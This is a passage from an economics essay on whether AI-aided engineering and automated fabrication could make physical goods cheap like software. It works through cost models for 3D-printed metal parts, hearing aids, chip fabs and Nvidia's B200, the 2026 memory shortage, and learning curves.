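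Companies may use the improvement to raise performance instead of lowering prices. Grosser cites an aerospace research group's estimate that the amount of software in aircraft has doubled about every four years for decades, which is a thousandfold increase over 40 years. Better programming tools helped engineers write all of it, and aircraft makers used them to build more complicated aircraft. Hoffman similarly expects much of the benefit from Prometheus to come from new kinds of goods.

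### Engineering as a share of the price

Spending on research and development gives a rough upper limit on what a firm could save if its engineering were free. American manufacturers that do research and development spend roughly 5% of their sales on it. Carmakers spend fairly close to that share, food companies nearer 1%, and drug and semiconductor makers well over 10%. These budgets also pay for laboratories, prototypes and trials, so only part of the money goes to work that AI can do on a computer.

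At 5%, free engineering would take $2,000 off a $40,000 truck. The carmaker's suppliers have engineers too, however, and the price of their parts covers those engineers' pay. Potter's ratio of 1.8 for the parts of the BMW i3 implies that inputs make up about 56% of cost. If the same held at every stage of the supply chain, and every firm spent 5% of its sales on research and development, the total would be

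5% × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …) ≈ 11%

The truck would cost about $35,500 if nobody in its supply chain had to pay for engineering. Even this estimate overstates the saving, because mines and steelworks spend much less than 5% on engineering.

### Did AI make the chess robot's arm cheaper?

A better design can save far more than the engineers' pay. The chess robot's arm, whose cost fell from around $40,000 to $1,000, looks like an example, but several things can cause a drop like that, and the two prices alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

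Higher sales volume could explain the whole fall in cost, without AI or any change in the design. An arm that costs $3.6 million to design and $900 to make would have an average cost of about $40,000 if the company sold 92 of them, and $1,000 if it sold 36,000. The requirements may have changed too. An arm for a car factory has to lift heavy parts quickly for years, while a chess arm moves light pieces across a small board, so it can use weaker motors and a plastic frame. Cheaper motors and electronics from suppliers would lower the cost further.

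AI might still have cut the cost a lot. Software that uses a camera to control an arm can correct small errors as they happen, which lets the maker use less precise gears. That would lower the marginal cost, and the saving would probably be bigger than any on engineers' pay. To measure it, the company would have to compare two arms that do the same job and sell in the same numbers, one designed with AI-aided engineering and one without. Without that comparison, the share of the $39,000 due to AI is unknown.

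### Testing decides which redesigns are worthwhile

The rule for when the bracket's redesign would pay, *E* < *s* × *Q*, left out testing. If *V* is the cost of testing and certifying a change, the redesign pays only when

*E* + *V* < *s* × *Q*

with *E* for the engineering cost, *s* for the saving per unit and *Q* for the number of units, as before.

Suppose a new valve would cost $1.2 million to design and $300,000 to test and certify, and would save $12 per unit. The firm would need to sell 125,000 valves to recover the $1.5 million. If AI made the design free, the firm would still need to sell 25,000, a fifth as many. For the bracket, which needed no tests, the number fell to a hundredth of its old level.

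The result depends on the product. A kitchen hinge needs little testing, so cheaper design could lead to many better hinges. A part for an aircraft or a pacemaker might cost more to test than to design. Better simulation would help if engineers and regulators accepted fewer trials because of it. Halving the cost of testing the valve would lower the threshold to 12,500, but a firm that expected to sell 10,000 would still keep its old design.

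## What 3D printing shows about automated fabrication

Making a valve after it has been designed often requires a mould or die that fits only that part. 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, doesn't need one, because the printer builds the part layer by layer from a digital file. This makes it the closest existing test of whether physical goods can be copied like software.

So far, the economics of 3D printing are almost the opposite of software's. Printing removes the fixed cost of tooling, but each unit usually costs more than it would with a mould. It therefore makes one-off parts much cheaper, but not long runs of the same part.

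### How a metal printer works

*TransMatch* (2025) describes laser powder-bed fusion, the most common way to print metal. A recoater spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a build plate, and a laser melts the powder wherever the file shows solid metal. The plate then drops slightly, the recoater spreads more powder, and the laser fuses the new layer to the one below. After hundreds or thousands of layers, workers take the parts out of the loose powder, cut them off the plate and remove the supports, which are struts that hold up overhanging sections.

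Nothing in this process is specific to one part, so the same machine can print a valve and a hinge side by side, but printing takes time. *A Mathematical Programming Model for Minimizing Energy Consumption* (2024) gives figures for a printer with two 400-watt lasers that needs 11 seconds to spread each layer of powder. If the layers are 0.05 millimetres thick, a part 10 centimetres tall needs 2,000 of them, and spreading the powder takes about six hours, not counting laser time.

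The melting can also go wrong. Molten metal spatters, bubbles leave pores, and sometimes a layer doesn't fuse fully with the one below. Uneven cooling leaves stresses in the metal. Manufacturers therefore heat-treat many parts, inspect critical ones for hidden holes, and machine the surfaces that have to fit other parts.

### What a printed part costs

These steps lead to a simple cost model:

cost per good part = (*h* × *m* + *p* + *l* + *f*) / *y*

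where *h* is the machine hours per part, *m* the hourly cost of the machine, *p* the powder and other materials, *l* the labour, *f* the finishing and inspection, and *y* the share of parts that turn out good. If a tenth of the parts fail, each good one costs 11% more.

Sæterbø, Solvang and Pourhejazy (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Additive Manufacturing Alternatives for Producing Steel Parts*, estimated the cost of printing a steel gripper for a robot arm, about the size of a matchbox. Their printer cost 20 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $2 million) and could hold 72 grippers at once. They assumed it would run 67% of the time for ten years and that every part would be usable. The table applies the model to their inputs. Labour includes finishing, and the cost of each gripper includes a sixth of the cost of a build plate.

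| Cost per gripper (NOK) | One gripper in the printer | Full build of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 2,666 | 1,154 |
| Steel powder | 288 | 288 |
| Labour, including finishing | 4,000 | 450 |
| Build plate and filters | 967 | 749 |
| Electricity | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 7,925 | 2,643 |

Their own simulation gives totals about 3% higher. A single gripper is expensive mainly because workers spend five hours preparing the printer and finishing the part. In a full build, most of that work is spread over 72 grippers, and machine time becomes the largest cost. At that scale, robots that did all the labour for free would cut the total cost by only 17%.

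The machine charge covers only wear. If the owners also required a 10% return, the charge would rise by about NOK 720 per gripper. It also depends heavily on how much the printer is used. Vernon writes in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that workshops making small batches may use their equipment only 10 to 20% of the time. If this printer ran 15% of the time, a gripper from a full build would cost about NOK 6,640.

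Sæterbø and colleagues compared printing with computer-controlled machining, in which a cutting tool carves the part from solid metal. Workshops quoted NOK 5,624 to 7,296 per gripper, so printing them in a full printer looks much cheaper. But the comparison favors printing, because the quotes are prices that must cover the workshop's overheads and profit, while the printing figures are only costs. The gripper's shape also suits printing, and the model assumes no failures. Sæterbø and colleagues expect machining to regain the advantage in many cases once failed parts and other real-world problems are included.

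Older figures are similar. A 2014 review by NIST, the American standards institute, includes estimates for a stainless-steel part in which machine costs averaged 63% of the total, materials 18% and finishing about 8%, though finishing may take a larger share for many parts. Another study left out energy because it was under 1% of the cost. *Activity-based costing of laser powder-bed additive manufacturing incorporating discrete event simulation* (2025) modelled the whole process in more detail and found that the work after printing adds significantly to the total cost.

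### What better design can reduce

A lighter part needs less powder and less laser time. In *Generative Manufacturing* (2024), a design program calculates printing time as the mass of the part and its supports divided by the printer's speed. It then adds the costs of materials, setup, support removal and inspection, and searches for shapes that stay under a cost limit. Software like this can save metal and choose shapes that need fewer supports, but it can't do much about the price of the printer or the hours needed to prepare it.

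*Methodology for Cost Estimation using Characteristic Factors in Additive Manufacturing* (Asami, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of printing and machining a steering bracket for a student racing car. The printer was a cheap type that squeezes out metal mixed with a binder, and a furnace then removes the binder. A batch of 19 brackets would cost €4,019 to print and €3,528 to machine. For printing to match the cost of machining, the bracket had to be 26 to 28% lighter, depending on which way up it was printed. The researchers gave design software the loads and the available space, and it removed metal the bracket didn't need. This cut the weight from 196 grams to 133, or 32%, which made printing cheaper than machining.

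They checked the strength of the new bracket only in simulation. The simulation showed high stresses around the bolts, which they attributed to a simplification in the model. That may well be right, but somebody would have to test a real bracket under load to be sure.

If software made the Norwegian gripper 32% lighter, and its printing time fell by the same share, its cost in a full build would fall by about 17%. Better printing settings might save about as much. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts these settings to reduce spatter and defects. If such a system raised the share of good parts from 80% to 95%, each good part would cost 16% less.

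Divergent, a Californian company, commercially combines design software and 3D printing to make structural parts for sports cars, including the Czinger 21C, which its sister company builds. The technology suits sports cars because buyers pay a lot for lower weight and makers sell too few cars to spread the cost of tooling very far.

### When a mould is cheaper

If a mould or die costs *T*, each moulded part costs *c* and each printed part costs *c*ₚ, the two methods cost the same when *T* + *cQ* = *c*ₚ*Q*. The break-even quantity is therefore

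*Q* = *T* / (*c*ₚ − *c*)

Below that quantity printing is cheaper, and above it the mould is.

NIST reports all three numbers for the aluminium landing gear of a model aeroplane. A die for casting it cost €21,000, after which each set cost €21.29. A printed set cost €526.31, of which €472.50 was machine time. The break-even is therefore about 42 sets (€21,000 divided by the difference of €505.02 per set). The other rows show what would happen if printing got cheaper while casting stayed the same.

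| Assumption | Cost of a printed set | Break-even quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | €526 | 42 |
| Machine time at half the cost | €290 | 78 |
| Free machine time | €54 | 646 |
| Free machine time, and metal as cheap as for casting | €31 | about 2,260 |

Even if machine time were free, the die would be cheaper than printing for runs of more than 646 sets, because printing needs expensive powder and more preparation and finishing.

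Cheaper engineering could also help casting. Vernon points out that the steel in a die costs little and most of the expense is skilled labour and office work, such as designing and testing the die. If software cut the cost of this die to €2,100, the break-even would fall from 42 sets to about four. AI could therefore make printing less competitive with casting even as it improved printed parts.

Plastic parts can have a much higher break-even volume. NIST describes a lamp holder that cost about €1.20 to €1.30 to print, depending on the machine. A moulded one cost only a few cents once the mould existed, but the mould cost tens of thousands of euros. Printing was therefore cheaper for up to 73,000 lamp holders on one printer and 87,000 on another. The material for a printed lamp holder cost more than thirty times as much as for a moulded one, but this didn't make printing more expensive at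 those volumes because both amounts were small compared with the cost of the mould.

### Why printing won in hearing aids

A custom hearing aid shell has to fit one person's ear. A mould would make only one useful shell, so its cost would be part of the marginal cost, and printing can be cheaper even if it is slow. The shells are also small, so many fit in a printer at once.

Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta report in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (2019) that hearing aid manufacturers switched almost entirely to 3D printing in fewer than 500 days in the mid-2000s, after better scanners and a suitable plastic had become available. The number of production steps fell from nine to three: scanning the ear impression, modelling the shell and printing it. According to a 2021 briefing from the US International Trade Commission, the American manufacturer Starkey prints 98% of its hearing aids.

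Many people expected printing to reduce trade, since a clinic could download a file and print the hearing-aid shell on site. Freund and colleagues tested this with export data from 1995 to 2016, covering 117 countries and 330 products. They compared the growth in hearing-aid exports after 2007, when printing had become common, with the growth in exports of similar high-tech products. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the extra growth to printing on the assumption that hearing-aid exports would otherwise have grown like those of the other products. They also allowed for each country's usual exports of each product and for events that affected all of a country's exports in a given year.

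Trade in hearing aids grew by 58% more than the comparison implied. Freund and colleagues also compared hearing aids with a mix of other products weighted to match hearing aids' earlier trade, and again found an increase. Anything else that boosted hearing-aid exports around 2007 would still look like an effect of printing. In the journal version, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) reduced this problem by using the different dates on which manufacturers adopted printing. They estimated the rise in exports at roughly 80% and found no sign that production had moved closer to customers.

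Hearing aids are light, so they are cheap to ship, and making them at scale takes scanners, software and specialised technicians as well as printers. Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore remained the main exporters, although China, Mexico and Vietnam gained ground. Freund and colleagues also found faster trade growth for 35 other products that manufacturers partly print, but the effect was weaker for heavier goods and might reverse for bulky ones. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* adds that the boost to trade could be short-lived if local producers or consumers get easier access to printers.

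The savings were substantial but far smaller than those of software. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by around 25% after 2007, though cheaper electronics or a change in the mix of models may explain some of that drop. Only part of it reached patients, who typically still paid more than $2,300 for one hearing aid. Printing made the shell cheaper and better, but a hearing aid also contains a microphone, a speaker and a chip, and somebody has to fit it.

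### From home printers to print services

Around the same time, hobbyists began to build cheap printers for the home. In 2005, the engineer Adrian Bowyer started RepRap, an open-source project at the University of Bath to design a printer that could make many of its own parts. RepRap printers could make plastic brackets for another printer, but the motors, electronics and metal rods still had to come from factories. The designs spread freely, much as software does, and companies based cheap commercial printers on them.

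By the early 2010s, some people expected home 3D printers to transform manufacturing. Rifkin's forecast of nearly free goods drew on this hope, and Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, predicted a new industrial revolution in his book *Makers*. In SoTA Letters' *Prompt-to-Print*, Anderson writes, "I was wrong." For most of the following decade, 3D printing was a hobby and a way to make prototypes, while the big Chinese factories grew.

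Material costs are one reason. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Additive Manufacturing as a Service* (2025) found that the plastic for a small ring costs only €0.07 to €0.17 on desktop printers. But even at the lowest price it lists, about €23 per kilogram, a 2.5-kilogram plastic chair would need €58 of material, more than a simple moulded chair costs in a shop. Most household goods also combine plastic with metal, cloth or electronics, which a desktop printer can't make.

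Local printing also needs more machines, each of which spends more time idle. NIST cites a study which found that printing spare parts for the cooling ducts of F-18 fighter jets would cost $1.0 million a year at one central site and $1.8 million near the air bases. Local printing would save on storage and transport, but the extra printers and staff would cost more than it saved.

The industry has still grown a lot. ASTM International (2026), which publishes the annual Wohlers Report, puts worldwide revenue from 3D printing at $24.2 billion in 2025, up 10.9% from 2024. NIST had earlier calculated that 2025 revenue would exceed $16.0 billion only if adoption outpaced its existing trend. NIST also forecast that revenue would reach $50 billion between 2029 and 2031, but at 2025's growth rate it would do so in about 2032. The 2025 total is also less than 1% of the roughly $3 trillion that Vernon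 gives for American manufacturing alone.

3Dnatives (2026) reports that defence brings in the most revenue, followed by aerospace, medicine and research. These customers often buy complicated parts in small numbers, which fits the break-even formula. 3D Printing Industry's *AM Sector Revenue Reaches $24.2bn as Growth Shifts from Machines to Services* reports that companies that print parts for others earned $11.7 billion in 2025, nearly half of the sector's revenue. Revenue from these printing services grew by 15.5%, while ASTM International reports growth of only 3.6% in sales and servicing of printers. In 2014, NIST noted that many people thought a "copy shop" where individuals send in their designs was less likely than factories adopting the technology themselves. Today's print services are similar to that copy shop, though they mostly serve businesses.

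Like 3D printers, laser cutters and bending machines can make a part from a file without part-specific tooling. SendCutSend, an American company that relies mainly on these machines, lets customers upload a drawing of a metal part, quotes a price immediately and usually delivers within days. Vernon reports that it sells more than $100 million of parts a year. He argues that most of the cost of a small order used to be office work, such as preparing quotes, programming machines and sending invoices, and that the steel is often only a few percent. Software can do nearly all of this office work, so small orders can get much cheaper even if fabrication doesn't.

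### Faster printers and cheaper powder

Supporters of printing reply that the technology is still improving, and they have good evidence for plastic. Anderson says that desktop printers from the Chinese company Bambu Lab cost as little as $300 and are about six times as fast as professional printers were a decade ago. Bambu Lab has sold an estimated 3 million printers since 2022, as many as the whole industry sold in the previous decade, and Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry* reports that the company forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion. Anderson also says that the break-even against moulding now often exceeds 10,000 units for plastic parts that don't need high strength or a polished surface. This is a rough figure for typical parts, and the lamp holder's break-even was already much higher.

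Progress in metal printing is harder to measure. NIST's stainless-steel example, from 2012, assumed a printer costing €500,000 and powder at €89 per kilogram. In 2025, Asami and colleagues used prices of €450,000 for a printer, €97,800 for a small one, and €60 per kilogram for powder. These are single price quotes for different products, so they are only weak evidence that prices fell. Also in 2025, Sæterbø and colleagues paid the equivalent of about €200 per kilogram for another kind of stainless-steel powder.

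A cheaper printer also doesn't make parts proportionally cheaper. Asami and colleagues estimated that 100 of the original racing-car brackets would cost €11,131 to make on the €450,000 printer and €9,597 on the small one, a saving of only 14%. Machining them would cost €9,760.

Printer speed affects the cost of a part more than the price of powder does. In NIST's example, making the printer about three times as fast would cut the cost of a part roughly in half, whereas halving the price of powder would save about 6%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Cost Effectiveness of Laser Powder Bed Fusion for Heavy Duty Applications* (2025) describes one way to print faster. The laboratory and the engine maker Cummins printed test pieces with fast settings for the inside and finer settings for the surface, where quality matters most. They have not yet shown how much this would save on a finished engine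 part.

If the printer became three times as fast, powder halved in price and robots did all the labour for free, the Norwegian gripper would cost about NOK 1,310 in a full build, half of what it costs now. If an ordinary buyer would pay NOK 5,624, the lowest quote for machining, the gripper would have to cost no more than about NOK 280 to be software-like. The powder alone costs slightly more than that at today's price.

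The steel itself probably accounts for less than half of the powder's price. Sæterbø and colleagues list ordinary steel welding wire at NOK 82 per kilogram and their stainless powder at NOK 2,363. The stainless alloy explains some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from turning metal into fine, even grains and selling it in small quantities. If automation cut the powder's price to that of the wire, the metal in a gripper would cost about NOK 10.

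## What chip factories show about capital

Computer chips come closer to printed software than almost any other physical product. Like a metal printer, a chip factory copies a digital design. The printer melts one small spot at a time, so every extra part takes machine time, but the factory prints a whole pattern of tiny features at once. It runs largely without manual labor, on silicon discs that cost little more than $100 each.

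A silicon disc that costs about $100 can leave the factory worth $17,000 or more. Counting only the silicon, the output-to-input cost ratio is above 100, compared with 1.8 for the parts of a BMW i3. Wages explain little of this gap, and much of it goes toward some of the most expensive machines in the world. Chips may therefore not have the enormous room to get cheaper that Musk's reasoning implies.

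### Design firms and fabs

Intel and Samsung both design chips and make them, but much of the industry splits the work. The Taiwanese company TSMC, founded in 1987, makes chips only to other companies' designs, so firms such as Nvidia and Apple can sell chips without owning a factory. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report.

The customer sends a finished design file, and specialists turn it into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. In the chip factory, or fab, a lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch away or add material according to the pattern, and the wafer goes back for the next layer. This takes hundreds of steps over several months. Machines then test the chips and saw the wafer apart.

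Masks are tooling, like the mould for a plastic lamp holder. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. A $30 million set adds $6 to the cost of each chip in a run of five million, but $30,000 in a run of 1,000.

### What one Nvidia chip costs

Once the masks exist, the cost of a working chip depends on the wafer:

cost per good chip = wafer price / (chips per wafer × yield)

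where the yield is the share of chips that work. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, contains two large pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI puts the wafer price at $17,000 and the most likely yield at 60%. About 62 pieces of that size fit on a round wafer 30 centimetres across, so each good one costs

$17,000 / (62 × 0.6) ≈ $457

and the pair costs about $914. At a yield of 40%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the pair would cost $1,371. Small chips are much cheaper because more of them fit on a wafer and a single defect ruins less silicon. A phone chip of 100 square millimetres would cost about $36, assuming a 90% yield and the $20,000 that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for a wafer of the more advanced "3-nanometre" generation.

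The two pieces of logic (the silicon that does the calculating) are a small part of the B200's cost, as Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* shows:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic chips | $900 | 14% |
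| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 per gigabyte. Packaging joins the memory and logic on a single base, and if the package fails its test, Nvidia loses everything on it. Each package contains $3,800 of logic and memory, so at an 80% success rate, scrap adds about $950 to the cost of each working B200. Epoch AI is quite unsure of the success rate and estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700.

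Nvidia reportedly sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000, so manufacturing accounts for 16 to 21% of the price. Design accounts for some of the rest. Nvidia's chief executive said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip architectures and designs, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's model includes 4.5 to 5 million chips of this generation, so $10 billion works out to $2,000 to $2,200 per chip.

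The $6,400 that Nvidia pays includes its suppliers' profits. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was about 60%. If we remove that margin from the price of the logic and packaging, and assume that half the price of the memory is also margin, the B200 costs roughly $3,200 to make, before any return to the owners of the fabs. That is 9% of a $35,000 price. So an AI processor, although extremely expensive, is fairly close to the 5% line for a software-like good, but still above it.

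### What the factory pays for

TSMC's accounts show that labour is a small share of a chip's cost. In 2025, making and packaging chips cost the company NT$1,528 billion (about $49 billion). Depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of plant and equipment, was 42% of that, and pay and benefits were 15%. The other 43% covered everything else, including chemicals, gases, electricity and repairs. If robots did all the production work for free, TSMC would save 15% of its manufacturing cost, or 6% of its revenue. Even this overstates the saving, because part of the pay is a bonus that rises with profits.

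Depreciation behaves like the fixed cost in *F*/*Q*. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024, while the depreciation in its manufacturing cost rose by only 3.5%, so depreciation per wafer fell by 11%. In AllMind's transcript, *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management gave busier fabs as a main reason gross margin rose from 56.1% to 59.9%. The margin had reached 67.7% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

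TSMC has to keep buying machines to stay in this position. It spent NT$1,272 billion ($40.9 billion) on plant and equipment in 2025, a third of its revenue and nearly twice its total depreciation. MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a budget of $52 to $56 billion for 2026. Government grants covered NT$76 billion of the 2025 spending.

A new advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion. TSMC's earlier plan for Arizona called for three factories at a total cost of more than $65 billion. Most of the money goes on equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. A standard machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type about $380 million. Each has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors so smooth that only one supplier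 makes them.

### A half-empty fab and a new one

The annual report describes fabs as "largely fixed cost assets once they are in operation." As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a fab costs $20 billion and can process 30,000 wafers a month. A tenth of its value wears out each year and its owners require a 10% return, so the capital charge is $4 billion a year. Staff cost $300 million a year, and each wafer uses $2,500 of materials, power and repairs.

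| Cost per wafer | Full fab | Half-empty fab |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | $11,100 | $22,200 |
| Staff | $800 | $1,700 |
| Materials, power and repairs | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Average cost | $14,400 | $26,400 |

In the half-empty fab, one more wafer adds only $2,500 to the owner's costs, because the machines and staff are there anyway. At $2,500 a wafer, the silicon for a B200 would cost about $134. An owner short of customers might accept an order at $5,000 a wafer, but nobody would build a fab to sell at that price. When the cost of replacing the fab is included, each wafer costs $14,400, nearly six times the short-run marginal cost of $2,500.

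TSMC's actual manufacturing cost averages about $3,300 per wafer, much less than in the example. The company makes many wafers with older, simpler processes, in fabs whose equipment it has already written off.

Based on the same table, a wafer from the full fab would cost 6% less if the staff cost nothing, and 38% less if automation halved the cost of building and equipping the fab. To make chips very cheap, AI and robots would have to do the work at ASML, its mirror supplier and the construction firms, as they would under the third view. So far the price of the best lithography machine has gone up, though each new type can also print finer patterns.

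### The memory shortage of 2026

When a fab is full, a customer who wants one more wafer has to outbid another customer for it, so the cost of materials no longer matters much to buyers. Phone and computer makers faced this competition in 2026, when AI companies bought so much memory that too little was left for everyone else.

The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, and the two compete for factory space. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates that total spending on components for the main AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the last quarter of 2025, four American designers of AI chips were taking 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. *Your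 Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites the market research firm IDC as saying that long-term contracts and AI orders now absorb about half of all memory capacity, including the flash memory that stores files.

In August, IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that the average smartphone price would rise by 27.6% in 2026 to $581, which implies about $455 in 2025. In December, IDC reduced its forecast for the 2026 drop in shipments to 14% but predicted a further fall of 12.6% in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. It expects the average price to reach $682 in 2027, about 50% above the 2025 level. People would then spend around 13% more in total than in 2025, on 25% fewer phones.

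The average price rises by 50% partly because cheap models disappear, so the same phone won't necessarily cost 50% more. Gangwar reports that makers are likely to raise prices by 10 to 30%. The people hurt most are those who can't afford anything more expensive than the cheap models. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, and GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) gives a forecast of about 180 million for 2027. That would cut their share of the market from roughly two-fifths to less than one-fifth.

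IDC also expects makers to ship 227 million PCs in 2027, the fewest since 2005, and Faisal reports that the firm expects PC prices to rise into 2028. Counterpoint, another research firm, forecasts a slightly smaller fall in phone shipments than IDC does. GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) converts Counterpoint's forecast into 81 phones shipped in 2027 for every 100 in 2025, and 86 in 2028. IDC's figures give about 75 for 2027.

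A gigabyte of phone memory doesn't take more silicon, power or labour to make than it did in 2025. Most of the price increase therefore comes from scarcity, and memory makers can charge it because nobody can quickly copy their factories. Scarcity also affects AI companies. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that the next generation of high-bandwidth memory will cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the 192 gigabytes in a B200 would cost about $10,200, more than the whole chip costs to make now.

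More capacity ends shortages, but the delay varies. In early 2025, packaging was the bottleneck, and the four designers were using 99% of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2025, the designers' share had already fallen to 83%. But a memory fab takes years to build and equip, and IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before late 2028.

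This memory shortage is a small version of the early shortage that Binder predicts for a robot-building boom. It happened without robots because AI companies could afford to outbid phone makers. But memory has gone through many shortages and gluts, so a few years of high prices don't mean it will stay expensive. If AI spending fell sharply after the new fabs opened, memory could become very cheap for a while.

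### What AI has done for chip design

Engineers have used software to lay out chips for decades, and machine learning has taken over some of the slowest jobs. For each new manufacturing process, Nvidia redraws its standard cells, the small circuits it reuses all over a chip. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that this used to take about ten people most of a year, and that an AI program running on a couple of Nvidia's processors completed 92% of the cells in a few days.

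Google's AlphaChip is the most famous and most disputed example. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where to put large blocks, mainly memory, on a chip. Good placement shortens the wires between them, which saves power and time. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that the system produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

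Critics inside and outside Google argued that the comparison was too weak and that older methods did as well or better. One such method is simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. A team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's method in 2023 and found that the alternatives often beat it. Google replied that the team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Nature added a note of concern to the paper, then removed it in 2024 after an investigation. The paper stands with an addendum.

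Google has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its AI processors. This is good evidence that the layouts work, since a faulty one would have been very costly. But Google has not published a comparison with the best commercial tools for its own chips, so its use of the layouts doesn't show that they are better than what those tools would have produced.

Engineers have since used AI for more than placement. Google announced in 2025 that its coding system AlphaEvolve had found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming processor. The AI tools that Synopsys and Cadence sell to chip designers try thousands of settings to make a chip smaller or reduce its power use. The 12-hour analog designs that Bezos attributes to Prometheus would be a larger step if they work once manufactured.

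A 2024 industry survey sponsored by Siemens found that only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt. A mistake that reaches the factory can require a new set of masks and delay the chip by months. AI that catches errors earlier could save more than AI that draws circuits faster.

Free design would save at most about $2,200 on a B200, or 6% of a $35,000 price. It would help specialised chips much more. If a chip for hearing aids or factory robots cost $100 million to design and sold 10,000 units, design would add $10,000 to each. If design were free, masks at $30 million a set would still add $3,000 to each chip, so the designers would probably choose an older process with cheaper masks.

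A better design could also lower the marginal cost. If each piece of logic in the B200 were 10% smaller, about 70 would fit on a wafer instead of 62, saving around $100 per chip, plus a bit more from higher yield. A larger gain would come from getting more calculations out of the same silicon and memory. If a redesign let a $6,400 chip do 20% more calculations, each one would need 17% less of everything in the chip, including the memory. Companies would still have to wait for space in a fab to make the new chip.

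### Cheaper transistors

The strongest evidence on the other side is the falling price of transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build chips. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors and sold for about $60 in 1971, or 38 transistors per dollar. The two logic chips in a B200 have 208 billion and cost about $914, or 228 million per dollar. That is about six million times as many per dollar, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because Intel's price also covered design, packaging and profit, but the fall in cost per transistor would still be enormous after correcting for those.

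Most of the fall in the cost per transistor came from making transistors smaller. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit where one did before, and for decades the price of processing a wafer rose much more slowly than the number of transistors on it. Wafers also grew from about 5 centimetres across to 30, which gives 36 times the area, and better control of dust and defects raised yields. But fabs became much more expensive. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. Chipmakers could afford this only because sales grew enough to spread the cost over far more chips.

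The latest generations have weakened this pattern. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered mass production in late 2025, fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometre process. If the yield stays the same, the price per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than 15%. TrendForce cites conflicting reports of the wafer price, one of a rise from $20,000 to $30,000 and another of a rise from between $25,000 and $27,000 to about $30,000. The first would make each transistor about 30% more expensive, while the second would change its price by no more than about 4% in either direction. According to PhoneArena, the larger increase would cause the first rise in cost per transistor at a major change of process.

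A writer on the industry forum SemiWiki treats the reported increase as a turning point for Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards more transistors at lower cost, and it may be one. But the price of a wafer includes TSMC's profit as well as the cost of production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* links the planned increases to the cost of new fabs and notes that TSMC has little competition for its most advanced processes. TSMC's gross margin rose by nearly 12 percentage points between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If that company-wide margin applied to a wafer sold for $20,000 throughout the period, the cost of making it would have fallen from about $8,800 to $6,500.

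## What past falls in cost show

Solar panels, batteries and artificial light have become far cheaper, though none as quickly as transistors. But American houses take about as much work to build as they did fifty years ago, or more. These records show how fast costs can fall and what has stopped them from falling.

### The learning curve

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time total production doubled. Economists have since found a similar pattern, the learning curve, in many other products:

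cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is cumulative production, the number of units made so far across all runs, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20%, that factor is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. If the millionth unit costs $100, the two-millionth costs $80 and the four-millionth costs $64.
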